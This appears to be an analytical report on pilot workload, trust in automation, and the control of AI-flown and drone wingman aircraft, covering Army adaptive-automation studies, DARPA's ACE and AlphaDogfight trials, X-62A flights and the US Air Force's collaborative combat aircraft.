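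Their data cannot support a limit of two drones. The median response time rose by about a third of a second between two drones and three, but fell most of the way back at four. If pilots had run out of capacity at two, four drones should have been at least as hard as three. None of the differences was statistically significant. The p-value for two drones against three was 0.17, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the number of drones made no difference. The researchers argue that the gap would have been significant without a few very slow responses in the two-drone condition, which they attribute to poor training. That may be right, but removing inconvenient results after seeing them is a weak way to establish a finding. The training effect also casts doubt on the rest of the comparison, because the number of drones increased as the pilots gained practice.

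The table also lists 59 responses, although five pilots answering eight queries should produce 40, and the paper does not explain the difference. Many of the responses came from the same few people, but the statistical test assumes that each one is independent, so the evidence is weaker than 59 responses would suggest.

Search time may also be a poor measure of awareness. The paper illustrates poor awareness with a pilot who looked at three wrong places on the map before finding the drone White, yet that search took half a second, about the same as the median with two drones. A pilot who pauses to remember before moving the eyes would also seem quicker than one who searches at once. The eye movements are more informative. When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at a different drone, frequently the one they had dealt with most recently. A pilot who confuses two drones this way could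 send the wrong one into danger, and the median search time would not show the confusion.

The pilots were not flying either. The experiment was part of their preparation for a larger set of full missions, and it tested only map reading and task assignment. Flying low over real ground would probably make it harder to track the drones. But Shillig and colleagues note that experts remember positions better when the positions make sense, so tracking might be easier in a real mission, where each drone is somewhere for a reason. The experiment did not test which effect is larger, but its method is an inexpensive way to study context recovery, which may be the main limit on fan-out.

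### Software that takes over when the pilot is overloaded

Adaptive automation is one remedy when the pilot's attention runs short. The software takes over some tasks when the pilot has too much to do and returns them when the pilot has too little. In principle, it works in a loop in which sensors monitor the pilot's heart, eyes or behaviour, a model estimates the pilot's workload, and the software reassigns tasks to keep that workload within limits.

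The Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied this idea in two experiments, published in its 2026 series of technical reports. Army aviators sat at a desktop computer and did four tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managing fuel tanks, answering radio calls addressed to them and pressing buttons when lights came on. Software could take over any of the four. The joystick task stands in for flying, but without the risk of a crash, and neither experiment involved a drone or a helicopter.

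Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 aviators in four ten-minute sessions each. In some sessions, the software took tasks away and gave them back by itself, which the researchers call a forced handoff. In others, it only suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided. The display was either open, with a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, or closed, with only the switches. The software did each job about as well as a beginner, with a target score of 80 or 85 per cent, so handing over everything was not always wise.

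Asking aviators before a handoff had clear advantages. The researchers periodically froze the screen and asked questions about the situation. On questions of understanding, aviators who had made the decision themselves scored 0.85 out of 1 with the closed display and 0.82 with the open one, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 after forced handoffs. They also did much better on the radio task, but slightly worse on questions about what was on the screen at that moment.

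Some of the gain in understanding may come from how the researchers tested it. One of their example questions was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people who switched the automation on themselves would more easily remember this. Knowing it is useful, since a pilot who doesn't know which tasks the software has taken may leave one undone or do it twice, but it is narrower than understanding the whole situation.

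Aviators who chose the automation also looked less at the fuel task while the software was doing it. With the open display, the task's share of their looking time fell from 33 to 14 per cent. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But their trust questionnaire showed no significant difference, and the software's reliability was the same in every session, so the results could reflect either well-placed trust or automation complacency. Looking away is sensible only if the software is reliable enough, and in this study it made beginner's mistakes.

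Vogl and colleagues' conclusions about the open display conflict with their own table of averages on most points. They conclude that it increased workload, made aviators worse at multitasking and monitoring, and weakened their ability to predict what would happen next, and they recommend closed displays as the default in flight. But in the table, aviators averaged 0.76 and 0.83 for multitasking efficiency with the open display and 0.62 and 0.64 with the closed one, where higher is better. They were also slightly better at monitoring the lights with the open display, and much better at prediction, scoring 0.72 and 0.54 against 0.21 and 0.36. Only understanding was better with the closed display.

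The table puts a minus sign on performance scores so that a higher number always means more workload, and someone may have made a sign error there or in the analysis. The main statistical test detects a difference across several measures together but doesn't show its direction. Neither the questionnaires nor the heart and pupil measurements found a difference in workload between the versions. Unless the laboratory corrects the table, the study is a poor basis for hiding the software's reasoning from pilots. It gives much stronger support for having the software ask before taking over.

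### Trust that does not show up in behaviour

The other experiment, reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), tested whether pilots who say they trust automation use it more. Seventeen aviators did the same four tasks in five-minute trials. They could switch the software on at any time, and it prompted them when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. They filled in one trust questionnaire before the trials and another after each trial.

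Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the software, and they used it about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent accurate. With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a modest link, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference in accuracy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. Still, pilots who rely equally on both versions have not matched their trust to the software's accuracy, and asking pilots whether they trust a drone is not a reliable way to predict how they will use it.

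The type of job mattered much more. Counting each aviator's four trials separately, the aviators had 68 chances to hand over each task. They handed over fuel management in 59 and tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the lights in 24. They mostly handed over tasks that needed constant small corrections and kept those that came as separate events. This suggests that flying is among the first tasks for a helicopter pilot directing drones to delegate, as the designers of drone wingmen also assume.

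Scores rose by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time the software was on, but using it more did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues think that the aviators kept watching the software even when it performed well. If so, automation can improve results without giving the pilot more time to think, and a commander who adds drones, assuming the software has freed up the pilot, could be counting on attention the pilot does not have to spare.

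Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. They may have accepted because they needed the help, which would be encouraging for software designed to assist overloaded pilots, or just to dismiss the prompt. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the prompts came when performance had already dropped and help was usually reasonable. A better test would include some bad suggestions and count how many the busiest pilots accepted.

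### When to ask and when to act

Together, the experiments support having the software ask pilots by default before it takes over a task. Pilots who chose the automation understood more about what it was doing, and those in the second study who switched it on without a prompt tended to leave it on for longer. Vogl and colleagues would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear explanation and a quick way for the pilot to take back control. However, asking takes up some of the pilot's attention, and a pilot who is unconscious or completely absorbed will not answer. A crew could reduce the demand on attention by agreeing before the flight, while they have time to think, which tasks the software may take over without asking and under what conditions. Neither experiment tested this.

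Detecting the overload is the harder problem. In the first experiment, a task model estimated workload from the simulation's script instead of the aviators' body signals, so the software had information about current events and the next five seconds. Vogl and colleagues built it this way because it is not yet feasible to turn noisy body signals into reliable decisions. Combat has no script, and software that relies on countable tasks may miss the load that comes from worry or a difficult decision. An unexpected takeover would do the most harm at those moments.

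It also matters which task the software takes over. If it takes over a drone's route while the gunner is dealing with a threat, the gunner loses some control but still makes the decision about the target. If it sorts the possible targets, it relieves the gunner of work that this decision depends on. The workload score might improve by the same amount in both cases, so a designer who optimises for workload alone has no reason to prefer automating the route.

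## DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and the fighter pilot as battle manager

The Army aviators who let software steer were using a desktop computer, with no real aircraft to crash. Fighter pilots have more reason to hesitate. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) to develop software that could fly a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft within sight of each other. ACE researchers also measured whether pilots trusted the software. This work got less attention than the flying, but it bears more directly on whether a fighter pilot can become a mission manager.

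### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA wrote that dogfights "should be rare in the future", but it still made a case for automating them. It argued that one pilot can direct many uncrewed aircraft only if software does the detailed flying, and that pilots will let software do this only if they trust it. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, because it is a hard test that builds skill and trust. Software that passed the same test could also earn pilots' confidence. Pilots would then change from operators of one aircraft to what DARPA called "mission battle commanders". Its later texts use "mission commander" and "battle management".

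A dogfight also suits machine learning because it has a clear objective and a measurable result, and the physics of the aircraft limits what can happen. A program can therefore fight a simulated opponent repeatedly and learn from the score.

On the programme's web page, *ACE*, DARPA divides the work into two levels. A human may develop the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvres and tactics of each engagement. This is close to the division in the drone patrol described earlier, except that in ACE the software also flies the aircraft the pilot is sitting in.

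The plan depends on whether trust earned in a dogfight carries over to other tasks. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says in Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that "dogfighting was the problem to solve", and he believes that every lesson applies to any task an autonomous system might get. This is plausible for engineering lessons, such as how to load new software safely into a jet, but less so for pilots' trust. A dogfight is a good test because it has one opponent, everyone knows it is hostile, and the winner is obvious. Those same features make it unlike the wider battle, in which a battle manager may have a dozen radar tracks to sort and no quick way to find out whether the choice was right.

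DARPA's division of work partly answers this objection, because a pilot who still chooses the targets needs to trust the software only to manoeuvre. The risk is that pilots who trust its manoeuvring will come to trust it with targets too. Trust may have spread in a similar way among the Patriot crews of 2003, whose system was good at stopping ballistic missiles but misidentified a friendly aircraft.

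Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who first ran ACE, saw trust as a matter of psychology as much as engineering. In Nextgov's *Critical Update*, he compares working with the software to riding a horse, which beginners wrongly treat as a "biological motorcycle". Riders learn to work with an animal whose thinking they cannot inspect. But they spend years with the same horse, while a pilot's software may change from one day to the next.

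### The AlphaDogfight Trials

ACE began with a contest in simulation. DARPA chose eight teams, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin, to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one combat. The organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory held the final online in August 2020, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the rules as Lockheed's team met them:

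- A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and a fight that ran out of time was a draw.
- An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the aircraft's nose. Neither side fired anything. Pointing accurately was enough.
- Damage per second was (3,000 − distance) / 2,500, with distance in feet. At 500 feet the rate was 1, at 2,000 feet it was 0.4, and at 3,000 feet it was zero.
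- An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet.

Lockheed trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually chooses the rewarded actions more often. The contest rewarded pointing a two-degree cone at a moving jet, which an untrained program does too rarely to learn from. The team therefore added rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent. It trained three programs with different styles, and a fourth program chose among them ten times a second.

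On the last day, software from Heron Systems, which was not a traditional defence contractor, beat Lockheed's by 16 fights to 4. It then fought an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course and wore a virtual-reality headset. Heron's software won all five fights, mostly by scoring gun hits within moments of the first pass. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's runner-up software also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

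Fifty times a second, the simulation gave the software its opponent's position, speed, attitude, rate of turn and remaining health, with no sensor error. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep sight of the other aircraft, sometimes over a shoulder, and judge its distance and intentions by eye. The organisers tried to make the contest fair by showing the human similar information in the headset, including the range, the closing speed and an enlarged outline of the enemy. Banger had better information than he would have had in the air, but he had to read it off a display while the software took in the numbers directly. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

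The program that chose among Lockheed's three styles gained up to 5 points for each step with the enemy in its sights and lost up to 5 when the positions reversed, although the penalty applied over a wider range of distances. An even exchange of fire therefore scored roughly zero. No pilot would accept that trade, least of all from software flying the jet the pilot is sitting in. Pope and colleagues trained one of the three styles to take the most damaging shots, and it sometimes left itself open to a counter-attack. That may be sensible for a cheap drone, but someone has to decide how much risk the software should take with each aircraft. That decision is part of the commander's job, although here engineers made it by adjusting a reward.

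The team also found that the same program, given the same starting position, sometimes won on one type of computer chip and lost on another. They suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently. The differences were around one part in a million, but with 50 decisions a second they accumulated until the fight took a different course. To fix this, the team rounded the inputs and outputs during training. Without this, a pilot who had learned a program's habits on one set of hardware could have been surprised by the same program on another.

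The 5–0 score is good evidence that software can manoeuvre and aim very precisely when it knows exactly where everything is. It is weak evidence about combat, and it has almost no bearing on trust between teammates, because Banger fought the software and never worked with it. DeMay and colleagues hope the result will build human confidence. Losing five fights might well convince a pilot that the software is good, but it wouldn't show the pilot when the software will fail.

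### The X-62A and the first live dogfights

In December 2022 the programme moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI programs from three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first, but skipping them saved a year or more. Ryan Hefron, by then the programme manager, reported no major problems. He found some differences from the simulations, which he thought normal.

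According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software consistently beat human pilots in the early simulations, but no rule stopped it from overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of its advantage may have come from manoeuvres that would have damaged a real jet. The engineers had to add the missing rule.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The crews progressed from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is their combined closing speed, they were a little over a second apart. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while it chased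 a crewed jet.

Hefron declined to say who won the 2023 dogfights because the results are classified. Later claims deserve caution. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng says that the company's software wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements, but he does not say against whom, or whether in simulation or in the air.

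The X-62A made 21 flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and the pilots aboard never had to take control away from the software, even during the dogfights. The software also broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in mock combat. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small number. If pilots had to take over on an average of one flight in eight, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of 21 flights in a row without a takeover. The engineers also reprogrammed the software almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of code in all. The flights therefore tested many versions, and none flew often enough to show how reliable it was.

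Some of the credit also goes to what the Air Force calls the X-62A's safety trips, code that keeps the jet within set flight limits, prevents collisions and blocks weapons use where it is not allowed. These safeguards make sense because nobody can yet fully explain what the learned software will do. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, says in the programme's video that neither civil nor military authorities have a way to certify machine learning for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely.

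The safety pilots on the X-62A were on the loop, but their main job was to watch the software, and two pilots were aboard during the build-up flights. A battle manager would be looking at other things. The flights were therefore made safe by conditions that DARPA wanted to remove, and they could not show how quickly a busy pilot would notice the software going wrong.

### Measuring trust in the Iowa jets

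General Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, insisted that pilots would resist drone wingmen unless they fully trusted them. ACE therefore set out early to measure trust. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which studies how people work in cockpits and owns several L-29 jet trainers, was collecting the data by March 2021, according to its notice *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* (2021). This was nearly two years before ACE software flew the X-62A.

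The laboratory could start so early because it did not need software that could fly a jet. In the two-seat L-29, a safety pilot carried out the software's commands, so the aircraft moved as if the software were flying it, while the pilot under test did battle-management tasks in the other seat. Sensors tracked that pilot's eyes and head and recorded the body's reactions. The idea was that a pilot who doesn't trust the software keeps looking up from the task to see what the aircraft is doing.

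Recording what a pilot does is better than relying on questionnaires, because in the Army experiments aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the software. Real flight also adds acceleration, noise and some fear, which a desktop simulator cannot reproduce. But the sensor readings are hard to interpret, since a racing heart could come from distrust, the strain of a hard turn or enjoyment. DARPA calls the readings "clues" to whether the pilot trusts the software.

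Colton Thompson, then a master's student at Iowa, studied how pilots' workload changed across the phases of a dogfight while an autonomous pilot was in control (*An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, 2022). He looked at features of the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, and features of the cockpit, such as the number of tasks and the information on the displays. If workload peaks whenever the aircraft pass close to each other, a good interface would hold back its requests until the pass is over. The public abstract describes these aims but contains no results.

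Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell, who had supervised Thompson's thesis, then tested a remedy in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026). ACE paid for part of the study. The pilots flew through live combat manoeuvres and did non-flying tasks related to the fight, with and without a new system that prompted their attention. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, trust and task performance. With the prompting system, the pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the software more and had a lower workload.

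All three results are in the direction the programme hoped for. The abstract does not include the number of pilots or the size of any effect, so it supports only a claim about direction. It also leaves unclear whether the order of flying with and without the system varied between pilots. If most pilots flew without it first, some of the gain could come from practice, as with the second session in the delivery-drone study.

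### Trusting software that is not really flying

Smith and Schnell describe the software in their experiment as "simulated to be in control of the aircraft". How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the pilots believed. If they knew a trained person was at the controls, some of their calm came from trust in that person. If they thought the software was flying, their reactions are better evidence about trust in software, but a human pilot may still have smoothed out its rougher commands or kept it away from danger. Either way, pilots have little opportunity to show distrust if the software never does anything alarming.

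The design still suits questions about attention, because a hard turn puts much the same demands on a pilot's eyes, hands and working memory whoever is flying. It also makes sense to find out where a display should put a warning before trusting untested software with two lives. The study cannot show how pilots would treat faulty software, because testing that would require software that flies the jet and sometimes makes mistakes.

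In January 2023 the Test Pilot School held what DARPA called a "Trust Capstone" in simulators, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. In its summary of the programme, DARPA credits ACE with the first in-air tests of an F-16 flown by software against one flown by a human pilot, and dates the flights to 2023 and 2024. Public accounts of those flights focus on the manoeuvres and the safety record, and contain no figures for pilots' trust.

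### Why more trust can be worse

One of ACE's stated aims was to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust", but increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. Glenn Taylor of SoarTech, one of the eight AlphaDogfight entrants, explains the difference in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), a conference talk about software that flies a dogfight while the pilot is busy with other tasks. He borrows definitions from Okamura and Yamada that use three probabilities: the pilot's chance of succeeding by hand, the software's actual chance of succeeding, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance.

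- Over-trust: the pilot thinks the software is better than the pilot, but it is actually worse.
- Under-trust: the pilot thinks the software is worse than the pilot, but it is actually better.

The numbers below are invented to show how the definitions work.

| Pilot succeeds by hand | Software succeeds | Pilot's estimate of the software | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 80% | Over-trust |
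| 60% | 90% | 50% | Under-trust |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | Neither |
| 60% | 70% | 99% | Neither |

Adding 20 points to the pilot's trust in the second row produces the third row and solves the problem, because the pilot now lets the better flyer fly. Adding trust in the first row only makes the pilot more committed to a bad decision. Researchers who find higher trust cannot tell which of these effects they have found unless they also measure how good the software was. Taylor draws the same conclusion and adds that calibrating trust sometimes means telling users to trust the system less.

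In the fourth row, the pilot is right to let the software fly, because it succeeds more often than the pilot would. But a pilot who thinks it succeeds 99 times in 100 will hardly ever check it, when it actually fails 30 times in 100. The definitions cover only the choice of who should fly. A battle manager also has to choose how often to check the software, which requires a roughly accurate estimate of its success rate.

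Smith and Schnell's results fit two explanations. The system's prompts may have alerted pilots when the aircraft needed watching and so freed them to work the rest of the time, which is good calibration. Pilots may instead have relied on the prompts and stopped checking for themselves. Either way, performance would improve and workload would fall if the prompts came at the right moments. The second explanation is plausible because people in the four-hour boredom study answered prompts faster while attending less.

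Taylor's team tried giving pilots evidence about the software as well as prompts. A virtual-reality cockpit showed the software's assessment of whether it was winning, level or losing, estimated its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warned of hard turns a few seconds ahead, since a pilot who is reading a map would not know that one was coming. Pilots found the winning-or-losing indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The turn warning was not fully working when the pilots tried it. Taylor also found that the software's assessment of the fight changed several times a second, much faster than a person can follow, so the display had to change more slowly. He adds that a poor interface could reduce trust in software that flies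 well.

A good test of calibration would include software that makes mistakes. PsyPost describes a simulator study outside ACE in which each pilot monitored four drone wingmen through six scenarios and had to report odd behaviour. One drone was unreliable in four scenarios, and every drone was reliable in the other two. A pilot's trust is well calibrated in such a test if it drops for the drone that errs and stays high for the others. Repeating the Iowa flights with occasional planted errors, and with the prompting system silent for some of them, would show which explanation is right. The safety pilot would make this fairly safe.

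### Did ACE make pilots into battle managers?

DARPA promised on its page that a single pilot could direct several uncrewed aircraft from a crewed one. No publicly reported ACE trial had a pilot do this. In the X-62A flights, software controlled one aircraft while pilots aboard monitored it. In the Iowa flights, one pilot did battle-management tasks in one jet. DARPA had always planned to use data from the live flights to simulate scenarios with many aircraft, and to leave live experiments on that scale for later. Hefron's team therefore tested whether a pilot can stop flying, which is necessary for the new role but only part of it.

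Lockheed Martin and the Iowa laboratory ran the closest live trial, which the company did not present as part of ACE. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s under software control, which worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets. Weapons and sensors were simulated. This time the software sent its commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots. The company called it the third test of its kind and the first with a human manager directing the aircraft in real time.

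That trial did have one person directing two aircraft, and the work was divided as DARPA had planned, with the human choosing the targets and the software doing the fighting. Lockheed Martin did not report the battle manager's workload, the number of orders or any mistakes. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* explains that companies often use jets with room for a pilot as stand-ins for drones, partly because US rules restrict uncrewed flights. It describes the battle manager as riding in the L-39, which leaves much more attention for directing other aircraft than flying the jet would.

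The War Zone also quotes Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics, who had flown in a jet while controlling a drone from a tablet. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about another aircraft at the same time. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced aircraft design division, said touchscreens were perhaps the fastest way to start experimenting but not necessarily the final answer.

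ACE was meant to solve Atwood's problem. In the earlier example, a person with nothing else to do could manage seven patrolling drones, and a pilot who could spare only a third of their time could manage two. If software flew the pilot's own aircraft and checking on it took a quarter of the pilot's time, the pilot could manage five. The quarter is only a guess, and the trust experiments would need to measure the actual figure.

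In many current experiments, unlike in ACE, the pilot keeps flying the fighter and software flies only the drones. For those pilots, ACE's main contribution is the software that flies the wingmen. Its findings about trust apply less well to them, because a pilot whose life depends on the software has a strong reason to keep looking up to check it, while a pilot whose drone is 30 miles away may look away for longer and could overtrust it without feeling any alarm.

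Some officers still want a person close to the fight. The Royal Australian Air Force commentary *The Future Combat Pilot: Asleep at the Wheel?* prefers a human who is physically involved, so that the person accountable for a strike is not far removed from its violence. It argues that the future pilot should spend most of the time maintaining awareness and managing the mission while the aircraft fights, but should be able to step in quickly. However, the more fully the pilot attends to the mission, the longer it takes to work out what the aircraft is doing before stepping in, and in a dogfight there may be only a second to do so.

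### From simulated targets to live sensors

The X-62A kept flying after the ACE dogfights. By 2024 the Air Force was converting six more F-16s for Project VENOM, a programme to test autonomy in several aircraft working together. Kendall had by then named ACE among the efforts contributing to the service's drone wingmen.

In 2026 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin addressed part of the perfect-information problem. Earlier test flights had typically given the software simulated target data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In tests called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried a pod that detects the heat of other aircraft, and the software used its noisy, incomplete readings to find its way to a live target, a T-38 jet. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered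 AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which does not give the number of failed attempts. The task was easier than a dogfight because an intercept ends when the aircraft reaches a good attacking position, before a close fight begins.

Parallel tests in April 2026, called HAVE HOLIDAYS, included software from an outside developer and stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to the Test Pilot School's account in EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). The safety rules are closer to a mission manager's work than any dogfight, because a manager who sets limits needs to know that the aircraft will keep to them unsupervised. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, more computing power and modern data links to other aircraft.

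Lockheed Martin says one benefit of the intercept tests is that pilots "gain bandwidth" for tactical information by handing complex tasks to software. Its announcement includes no measurement of the pilots' attention, and a safety pilot was aboard to watch the software fly. Flying the same jet with a second pilot who has a battle to manage, as in the Iowa flights, would test the claim.

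## The US Air Force's drone wingmen and the pilot who directs them

Under the US Air Force's plan for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), a pilot directs drones while flying a fighter. The Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). Most tests of controlling drones from a cockpit have used older drones as stand-ins, mainly General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger.

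### How an order reaches the drone

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the new drones in combat. He describes how pilots direct them in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel. An order goes through five steps:

1. The pilot enters the order on a screen in the cockpit.
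2. A datalink, which is a radio connection between computers, carries it to the drone.
3. The drone's mission autonomy works out how to do the task.
4. Flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air, flies the manoeuvres.
5. The drone reports back, and the pilot checks that it is doing what the order meant.

A drone can confirm that it received an order and still not carry it out as the pilot meant. Suppose a pilot orders a drone to patrol a gap in the north, and it flies to the right area but points its radar east. A screen that displays only "patrolling" would not show the mistake. The screen could also show what the drone is watching and what it will do next, but the pilot would need more time to read it.

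Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters, told the panel that mission autonomy supplies what a pilot would normally contribute in combat. Jensen's unit treats it much like a student pilot, who has to stay inside the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before trying anything harder. Because mission autonomy is separate from flight autonomy, engineers can replace it without changing the software that keeps the aircraft safe. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A ran a set of test tasks with Shield AI's software and repeated them with Anduril's on the same flight, according to Aerospace America (2026).

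Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects the pilot's screens to stay the same when the drone's software changes. That would save retraining, but it could also mislead pilots. Jensen says the software packages have different strengths, so two drones might respond differently to the same button. He would also like a pilot to be able to complain about a drone's behaviour after a flight and have it corrected by the next morning, though he thinks that may be some way off. A pilot who has learned when to trust one version would then have to learn when to trust the next, and the Air Force is still working out how to train pilots for this.

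### What the pilot can order

The most detailed public list of the orders a pilot can give a drone comes from a February 2026 test, in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the pilot could order the drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage simulated threats.

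These orders leave different amounts of work to the software. Moving a waypoint is close to steering, because the pilot has already decided where the drone should go. Under an order to patrol, the drone controls its own route and sensors, and under an order to engage a threat, it also chooses its approach and timing. Broader orders take less of the pilot's time but make the drone's behavior harder to predict. Briefing slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describe the drones as "battle managed" instead of flown, and call the orders "intent-based commands".

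In July 2026, a YFQ-44A drone fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. The drone can then run the firing sequence by itself, within limits the pilot has set.

One pilot can be both on the loop and in the loop with the same drone. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes the F-22's control of a drone in October 2025 as on the loop, but a drone still needs the pilot's approval to fire. A patrol may therefore need little attention until an enemy appears, when the pilot has to make decisions for the drones while their own aircraft is in the most danger.

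### How much detail pilots want

Helfrich told the panel that the first pilots to try the interface wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. As they grew more comfortable, and especially when their own tasks became harder, they asked to see less and began giving orders that he compared to a sports team's rehearsed plays. By then, they had watched the software work hundreds of times in simulation.

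That is a sensible way to build trust if the real drones behave like the simulated ones. Helfrich says they have so far, although engineers are still learning how to account for wind. But the pilots' behaviour also fits automation complacency, because they asked to see less when they were busiest. The information a pilot stops looking at after a hundred good runs may be what reveals a fault in the next one. Planting faults in the simulator would show whether pilots find them more slowly with the reduced display.

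### From the tablet to the October 2026 flight

The F-22, which has a single seat, will be the first fighter to direct the drones.

An F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone through a mock mission over a Nevada test range on 21 October 2025. General Atomics paid for the demonstration and Lockheed Martin led it, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. New radios connected the two aircraft, and a computer module added to the F-22 ran the software. Lockheed Martin (2025) called the interface "simple and intuitive", but neither company published measurements of the pilot's workload.

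In 2024, before this flight, Michael Atwood of General Atomics and John Clark, then at Lockheed Martin, voiced doubts about tablets. Their opinions carry some weight because both companies were developing such controls and had little reason to criticise them, but neither man was reporting a controlled test. The main difficulties are that a tablet takes the pilot's eyes away from the sky and the fighter's own displays, and that it needs a free hand while the aircraft may be turning hard.

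In the February 2026 flight from Edwards Air Force Base, the pilot used an interface called Bashi, made by Autonodyne. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that this replaced the tablet arrangement with government software running on the F-22 itself. But two days after General Atomics announced the flight, Jensen told the panel that the person in the crewed aircraft interacts "via tablet". Both accounts could be right if the software ran on the fighter's computer and the pilot still used a tablet to control it. Helfrich said the flight used the exact equipment the Air Force will field. If that includes a tablet, the service has improved the software without removing the problem Atwood described.

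A better screen would solve only part of the problem, because the pilot still has to recover the context and decide what the drone should do next. A built-in display that showed the drones and the enemy on one map could help with the context. BAE Systems is trying a helmet display instead, which Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, describes as a way to make a fighter pilot a one-person command centre. The helmet would let the pilot look outside more, but its symbols could cover part of the view.

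General Atomics then extended the tests to the F-35, announcing in May 2026 that one had controlled an MQ-20 through a datalink that used satellites in low orbit, according to Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. A satellite link could let a pilot direct a drone far beyond direct radio range, where the pilot could not see it and would depend entirely on the drone's own reports.

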